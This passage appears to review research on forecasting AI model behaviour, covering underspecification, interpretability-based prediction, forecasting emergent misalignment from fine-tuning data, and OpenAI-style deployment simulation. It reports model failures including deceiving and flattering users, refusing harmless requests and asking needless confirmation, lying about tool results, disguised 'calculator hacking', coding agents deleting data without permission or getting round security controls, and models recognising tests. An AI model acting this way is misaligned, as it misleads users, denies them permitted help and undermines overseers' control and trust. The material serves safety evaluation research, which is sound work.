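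But some differences between agents never appear in training. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider an agent trained to answer questions, some of them about things its developers cannot observe. The agent might report what its internal model implies, or it might give whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. These two possible agents answer differently only where the developers would be wrong, and there the developers can't supply the right answer. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an agent that reports what its internal model implies, even if the feedback is perfect.

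### Many models from the same training

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that training does produce the alternative models in these proofs in practice. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data.

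They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of

β − 1/D,

where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. If β is 0.6 and D is 2, infections grow by 0.1 per day. If β is 0.15 and D is 20, they also grow by 0.1 per day. But the standard equations then put the peak at about 1.5 per cent of the population infected at once in the first case and 30 per cent in the second.

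D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks. They trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network that differed only in their random seeds. The copies' accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent on ordinary pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but on heavily pixelated pictures the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary pictures was a poor guide to its score on pixelated ones.

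Copies can also differ in which shortcuts they use. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to rate how similar two sentences were, and all did about equally well on the usual test. They then had the versions rate pairs such as "a doctor is walking" and "a woman is walking". In some versions, the ratings closely followed the real share of women in each profession (a correlation of 0.7), while in others the link was much weaker (0.3).

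D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. If a shortcut scores better in training than the correct rule, all copies of a model should learn it and fail in similar ways. If several rules score equally well, the copies may fail differently, as the 100 copies of BERT did when subjects and objects were swapped. An account based only on the training environment can predict the first kind of failure, but for the second it can at most predict that copies will differ.

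### Does naming a heuristic escape the limit?

Bellot and colleagues assume that an agent is coherent, though they acknowledge that real systems may not be as rational as their theorems require. Ecological accounts suppose instead that an agent follows simple rules, which may be inconsistent with one another.

Prediction is harder without that assumption. Suppose 80 per cent of the training patients had high blood pressure, which is enough for the first theorem to guarantee treatment A for patients on the second drug. A system could instead have learned the rule "use A, unless the patient takes another drug, in which case use B". Nobody took another drug in training, so the rule worked as well as choosing A every time. But every new patient takes one, so the system gives them all treatment B. The theorem's guarantees therefore fail for such a system. Its negative results still hold, because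 an observer who can't rule out an action for a coherent agent can't rule it out for a wider class of agents either.

A forecaster can make a definite prediction by specifying which heuristic the system uses. In the original example, 40 per cent of patients had high blood pressure. If these patients always had headaches and nobody else did, the system might use A for patients with high blood pressure and B for the rest, or it might use A for patients with headaches and B for the rest. If the second drug raises blood pressure without causing headaches, the first rule leads to A for everyone and the second leads to A for only 40 per cent. Either forecast could turn out wrong, so both are real predictions. But both rules fit the training behaviour perfectly, so the forecaster has only replaced uncertainty about the internal model with an assumption about the rule.

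Bellot and colleagues' bounds can shrink in the same way. In the simplest case, we could assume that nothing hidden influences both blood pressure and recovery. The second drug would then give everyone the recovery rates of patients who already had high blood pressure, which were 100 per cent for A and 50 per cent for B. The preference gap would be exactly 0.5, instead of anything from −0.4 to 0.8. We can't confirm this assumption from the training data, because both complete models described earlier violate it and still fit the data.

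Naming candidate heuristics makes the problem more manageable. If there are only two candidates, one patient with headaches and normal blood pressure is enough to tell them apart. But the forecaster needs independent evidence for the shortlist, such as McCoy and colleagues' counts of the training pairs that supported each of their three heuristics.

Even after an agent fails, an observer may not be able to tell whether the cause was its decision rule or its model of the world. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) divides an agent's lost reward into a part caused by how it makes decisions and a part caused by errors in its model of the world. It proves that the same behaviour can be consistent with different divisions, however many episodes are observed, because the difference can lie entirely in actions the agent never tried.

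### Looking inside the model

Predicting an agent's behaviour in a new environment requires knowing what will change, because otherwise the preference gap can take any value. But this knowledge is seldom enough unless the agent has often met similar conditions. Testing the agent in environments that include the change usually helps more, because researchers can then observe what they would otherwise have to assume. When no such environment is available, the remaining option is to look inside the model for the rule that governs its behaviour.

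In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets as acceptable or unacceptable. Every acceptable string in training was properly nested, and every unacceptable one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. The two rules give different answers for strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested.

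All the networks scored at least 99 per cent on strings like those in training. On the new strings, some followed the nesting rule, others counted brackets, and a smaller group accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. This last rule gives the wrong answer for half of the unacceptable training strings, so the networks can't have been relying on it for familiar strings. It was probably left over from an early stage of training and reappeared only on unfamiliar strings. A list of the rules that fitted the networks' behaviour on familiar strings would not have included it.

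Li, Kaufmann and colleagues then examined the networks' attention, or how much weight they gave each bracket, on familiar strings only. Some networks consistently distinguished the places where more brackets had closed than opened, and these networks were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings. The pattern did not always cause this behaviour, since networks followed the rule more often when the researchers removed one version of it. It was still useful for prediction, but the researchers discovered this by comparing hundreds of networks, which would be far too expensive with leading models.

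In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One task asked whether an item's price lay between two limits. Earlier researchers had proposed that language models solve this by comparing the price with each limit separately. Huang and colleagues searched inside Llama for where it represents these comparisons. For each new question, they copied the representation into the model's processing of questions it had already answered correctly, and checked whether its answers changed as they should. If not, they predicted that the model would get the new question wrong.

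They measured success by how often a correct answer received a higher score than a wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. When they replaced the dollar sign with another currency symbol, their method scored 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the model's own confidence. It was the best method for eight of the ten changes they tried. On ordinary questions from a broad exam, where researchers know little about how the model reaches its answers, it did no better than confidence. The method also needs the new question, so developers can use it to flag a likely error when the question arrives, but not to predict which environments will cause trouble.

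## Forecasts made before training and before release

Forecasts are most useful to a developer before a decision that is hard to reverse, such as training a model on new data or releasing it to the public. In 2026, researchers published a forecasting method for each of these decisions. Alignment Forecasting uses the training data to estimate which kinds of failure will become more common. Deployment simulation has an unreleased model answer real users' past messages and counts how often it misbehaves. Both methods produce numbers that anyone can later check against the results.

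### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which they give a 20 per cent chance happen about 20 per cent of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If it rains on a fifth of all days, someone who forecasts a 20 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't distinguish the days when rain is more likely from the days when it is less likely.

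The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, also rewards a forecaster for telling cases apart:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well a forecaster ranks cases. It is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the event happened than to a randomly chosen case in which it didn't, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

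Suppose a forecaster gives five agents failure probabilities of 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the agents given 0.7 and 0.3 fail. There are six ways to pair an agent that failed with one that didn't, and the agent that failed had the higher probability in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. The Brier score is 0.158. Halving every probability would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged but raise the Brier score to about 0.24. A forecast of 0.4 for all five agents would also score 0.24.

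Any forecast therefore needs a naive baseline for comparison. If an event happens in a share s of cases, a person who always forecasts q has a Brier score of

s(1 − s) + (s − q)².

The best constant forecast, q, equals s, the share of cases in which the event happens. For an event that happens in 22 per cent of cases, this forecast scores about 0.17, while always saying "50 per cent" scores 0.25. A forecaster with a score of 0.20 would beat the 50 per cent forecast but do worse than someone who knew only how common the event was.

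### Reading the training data

Fine-tuning a model on data with a narrow flaw can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Developers may not foresee this from reading the data, and usually discover it by testing the trained model. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the effect before training. They fine-tuned 17 models on selections from 32 data sets and measured 16 failure modes, including deceiving the user, flattery and refusing harmless requests.

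Ten of the data sets each contained one kind of flaw in one field, such as business advice that praises bad plans. Six contained questions with accurate answers. The other 16 came from two public collections of instructions and chats, and the researchers mixed flawed examples into ten of those 16.

To measure a failure mode, Chen and colleagues asked each model 200 multiple-choice questions, 20 times each. In each question, one of the four options showed the failure. For example, when a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, the option showing the failure is to congratulate them. The researchers counted a failure mode as having increased only if the rise was statistically significant and exceeded the model's usual drift after harmless fine-tuning. About 15 per cent of these increases, excluding those from the harmless data sets, were still under 1 percentage point.

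Their forecaster combines four signals, all available before the model in question is fine-tuned on the new data:

- α is how often this failure mode increased in earlier fine-tuning runs with other models and data.
- γ is how coherently the new data push a model towards this failure mode. GPT-5 samples the data and writes a short report on any harmful patterns, and Gemini 2.5 Pro uses the report to give a score from 0 to 100.
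- B is the highest γ for any of the 16 failure modes, and so measures the data's strongest push towards any kind of failure.
- b is how often the model already chooses the bad option.

A logistic regression turns the signals into a probability. It measures each signal in standard deviations above or below its average, adds them up with weights fitted to the earlier runs, and converts the total z into a number between 0 and 1:

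z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

probability = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If every signal is average, z is −1.97 and the forecast is 12 per cent. If γ and B are both one standard deviation above average, the forecast rises to 48 per cent. If the failure mode is also one standard deviation more common than average, it rises to 71 per cent. Because B is the maximum of the γ scores, the two nearly always rise together, and the weight can be split between them almost arbitrarily in the regression. The negative weight on γ therefore does not mean that coherently harmful data are safer. Removing γ leaves the forecasts just as accurate.

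### How good the forecasts were

Chen and colleagues tested the forecaster on their five most capable models and on nine data sets, none of which they had used to fit the weights. The failure mode increased in 95 of the 426 test cases, or 22 per cent.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 22 per cent | 0.500 | 0.173 |
| Uses only the failure mode's past frequency (α) | 0.713 | 0.153 |
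| Open model fine-tuned to make these forecasts | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Logistic regression on the four signals | 0.801 | 0.134 |

The researchers also showed 17 frontier models 100 examples from each data set and asked them for a probability. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, so some did no better than guessing. When three frontier models could also see how weaker models had turned out after training on the same data, their AUROCs rose to between 0.72 and 0.76, still below the regression's.

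The regression's Brier score is about 23 per cent lower than the constant forecast's, a real but moderate improvement. The constant forecast's score does not depend on knowing the test results, because the failure modes had increased in about 25 per cent of the earlier cases, and forecasting 25 per cent every time would have scored almost the same. With the four signals, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases nearly as well as the regression, but its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that forecasting 22 per cent every time would have scored better.

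Much of the regression's AUROC comes from α, which reflects how common each failure mode is. That information can't help a developer who wants to know which of two data sets is more likely to cause, say, deception, because α is the same for both. On comparisons of this kind, α alone has an AUROC of 0.5, and all four signals together reach 0.79. Reading the data therefore helps predict which data sets are dangerous, but not which failure modes a given data set will increase. For predicting failure modes within a data set, α and b have an AUROC of 0.84, and adding the content signals makes no difference. Chen and colleagues describe the forecaster as mainly an estimate of how hazardous a data set is, with only a weak adjustment for the particular model.

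The 426 cases are also less varied than their total might suggest, because they come from only 27 fine-tuning runs and six of the nine test data sets are versions of the same chat collection. When the researchers split the models and data sets at random in 200 other ways, AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. They kept the test cases out of every design choice, which guards against overfitting, but they predicted held-out results from completed training runs, not the results of future runs.

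The method has so far covered only models trained to imitate about 1,000 written examples. It has not been tried on reinforcement learning, so it can't yet show whether rewards for finishing tasks make agents persist to the point of misbehaving.

### Do the signals identify a cause?

A signal can predict a failure without having anything to do with its cause. Chen and colleagues tested whether their signal could be used to prevent failures. They had a classifier use the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from 1,000 ordinary chats. If those examples caused the failures, removing them should reduce failures more than removing the same number at random. The table shows how much fine-tuning raised the average rate of bad answers, in percentage points.

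| Model | All 1,000 examples | 244 suspicious examples removed | 244 random examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.1 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

For GPT-4.1, random removal worked better, and Chen and colleagues have no tested explanation for this. The results were clearer when they set the share of flattering business advice in the data to a tenth. Filtering then reduced the harm by 26 per cent in one model and 59 per cent in another.

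The multiple-choice questions are only a proxy for what a model does in conversation. In a further test, GPT-5.5 held conversations of up to 30 turns with several versions of GPT-4.1 and rated how concerning their behaviour was from 1 to 10. The average was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after fine-tuning on all the chats and 2.91 after fine-tuning on only the filtered ones. The difference between the last two is too small to distinguish from zero. Ordinary chats may contain too little harmful material for filtering to matter. A more direct test would score the original probabilities against behaviour in open conversation.

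### Sampling situations from real use

Researchers wrote those questions and conversations, so nobody knows how often users create similar situations. The Berkeley psychologist Egon Brunswik raised the same problem about experiments on people in the 1940s and 1950s. Psychologists sampled their participants carefully but invented the situations they tested them in. Brunswik argued that they should also sample situations from the setting they wanted their results to apply to, a rule he called representative design. To study how well people judge size, he had a student estimate the sizes of whatever objects she happened to be looking at during her ordinary day.

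Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, do not mention Brunswik, but their method follows his rule. They work at OpenAI and used conversations from ChatGPT users who allow the company to use their data. The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying information.
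2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, then have another model count how often each known kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, measure real replies in the same way and compare.

Deployment simulation estimates the overall failure rate directly, without estimating separate rates for situations, strategies and failures. Its sample contains situations in roughly their real proportions, and the model selects its own strategy in each, so a forecaster can predict the failure rate without a theory of how the model selects strategies.

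Basing tests on real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9 per cent of conventional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of those from real use. For simulated conversations, the figure was 5.1 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

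### Simulation against simpler forecasts

Williams and colleagues compared forecast and actual rates of 20 kinds of undesired behaviour in three releases, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Across these 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 7 or 15 times in 100,000.

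The correlation makes the method look better than it is. Some of these behaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that separates the common from the rare will correlate strongly with the results. On the rates that Williams and colleagues list for GPT-5.4, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2. Excluding the behaviour that the simulation forecast worst would raise these figures to 0.95 and 0.88, but nobody knew in advance which behaviour to exclude.

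The simulation did better at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual test, which uses conversations chosen because earlier models had misbehaved in them. This test covers only nine kinds of disallowed content. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent), and the usual test did so in 7 (54 per cent).

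That gap partly reflects how Williams and colleagues treated ties. In three of the 13 cases, all about extremist content, the usual test found no failures in either model, and they counted each tie as a wrong prediction. Without these cases, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 and the usual test in 7. With the ties and smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 out of 27 and the usual test in 16. The simulation's advantage is still what we would expect from Brunswik's rule, because both methods use real conversations but only the simulation samples them at random.

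A harder comparison is with the assumption that nothing will change. The Brier score is of little use here, since someone who says that a behaviour will never happen scores almost perfectly if it happens 35 times in 100,000. Williams and colleagues instead scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts:

score = −[k ln p + (1 − k) ln(1 − p)],

where p is the forecast rate, k is the observed rate, and lower is better. The score heavily penalises a forecaster who expects a fairly common behaviour to be very rare.

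For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better than the "no change" forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. A test found no evidence that it was better overall (p = 0.66). The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
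| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Stating facts it has reason to think false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2, an increase that extrapolating from the old rate would have missed. But it also wrongly predicted a large fall in false statements, which reduced its accuracy more than any other error.

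The simulation was closer than "no change" for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues reasonably say that large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model. However, a forecaster can't know beforehand which rates will change, and selecting those behaviours afterwards leaves out most of the cases where "no change" was a good forecast.

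The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026, but these did not beat either baseline by a statistically significant margin. After the release, the team improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any of them looked at the results. The figures above use the new forecasts, which could not have been overfitted to those results but came too late to help OpenAI decide whether to release the model.

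### The calculator that the simulation missed

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

The errors could have come from users asking for different things after the release, or from differences between the simulated setting and the real one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate its replies in real conversations. The model and the conversations now matched real use, so any remaining error had to come from the setting. Most of the largest errors remained. With a perfectly realistic setting, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

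The researchers suspect that the main problem was generating replies with different software from that used to serve real users, and they say they have since fixed this. The same model, answering the same messages, thus behaved very differently because of a change in the system around it. An ecological theorist would want to know which feature of that system made the difference, but the simulation does not identify it.

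The method did better at discovering calculator hacking. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later simulated that model's release, their automatic search found it. Such a search can therefore find a failure nobody has listed, though this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. Rare failures are harder to find, because a sample of a million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

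### Later forecasts

OpenAI has continued to publish simulated rates when it releases models, but they have been hard to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that about 0.056 per cent of the model's replies would break the company's rules on harassment. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the real rates because it had changed the simulation too much since then. The method is hard to test if it improves after every release, because each set of forecasts then comes from a different version.

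The GPT-5.6 card contains one successful check of a forecast. OpenAI simulated its own employees' use of GPT-5.6 Sol as a coding agent and found that it seriously misbehaved more often than GPT-5.5, for example by deleting data without permission or getting round security controls. Monitoring of real internal use then found increases "of similar magnitude". OpenAI gives no figures for the comparison, so an outsider can confirm the direction of the forecast but not its accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

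### Forecasting a change of tools

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions change files and other programs. An unreleased model can't safely repeat those actions on live systems, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick out the real transcript from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6 per cent of the time. When the imitator could consult the original transcript, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services, that share rose to 49.5 per cent, almost the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

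All of these aids depend on records of tools that already exist, and forecasts can be less accurate when those records are out of date. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, so that researchers outside OpenAI could use the method. The forecasts were still informative for ordinary chat. But for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains few conversations that involve tools or longer tasks.

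A developer who plans to remove or rename a command can replay old conversations with the change already made, because users will probably keep asking for the same things. But if the developer plans to add an entirely new tool, past conversations won't contain the requests it will prompt. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method works when a model's capabilities change suddenly.

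One way round this is to simulate the users as well as the tools' responses. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) did this in *Screen Before You Serve* for customer-service agents at Nubank, a digital bank. Their simulator needs only a description of the agent and its tools, though it can also use past conversations. They compared four versions of an agent that handles bank card delivery, including one with added tools for looking up and changing a customer's address. The versions' simulated scores correlated highly with their scores in real use.

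This is the closest of these studies to a forecast about new tools, but it is weak evidence. It covered only four versions, and some differed in model or instructions as well as tools. Alcobaça and colleagues had also set up the simulator with real conversations from the same agents. They measured service quality, not misbehaviour, and two of them work for the company that makes the simulator. They later used simulation to develop a broader agent, which raised the share of cases resolved without human help by 4.9 percentage points in a live test. Versions that did badly in simulation were not tested live, so nobody knows whether some of them would have done well.

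Alignment Forecasting can't yet give specific predictions about a new tool, because its questions don't involve using tools and its data sets consist of written answers. But it can be used earlier than deployment simulation, before the developer has paid for training. It requires the training data, a few hundred questions and the results of many earlier fine-tuning runs (154 in this case). Deployment simulation requires a finished model and, for the best results, records that only the developer has.

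The two methods also differ in how much they explain. The logistic regression offers a partial explanation, since B reflects the idea that harmful data give a model a generally bad character and not just one bad habit. This implies that removing the harmful examples should help. Researchers can test that, though results so far are mixed. Deployment simulation doesn't explain why a model misbehaves. If an agent in a simulation repeated a failing download command forty times, a developer would know to expect this after release, but would have to run more simulations to learn whether the agent would do the same when a payment failed or a website refused access.
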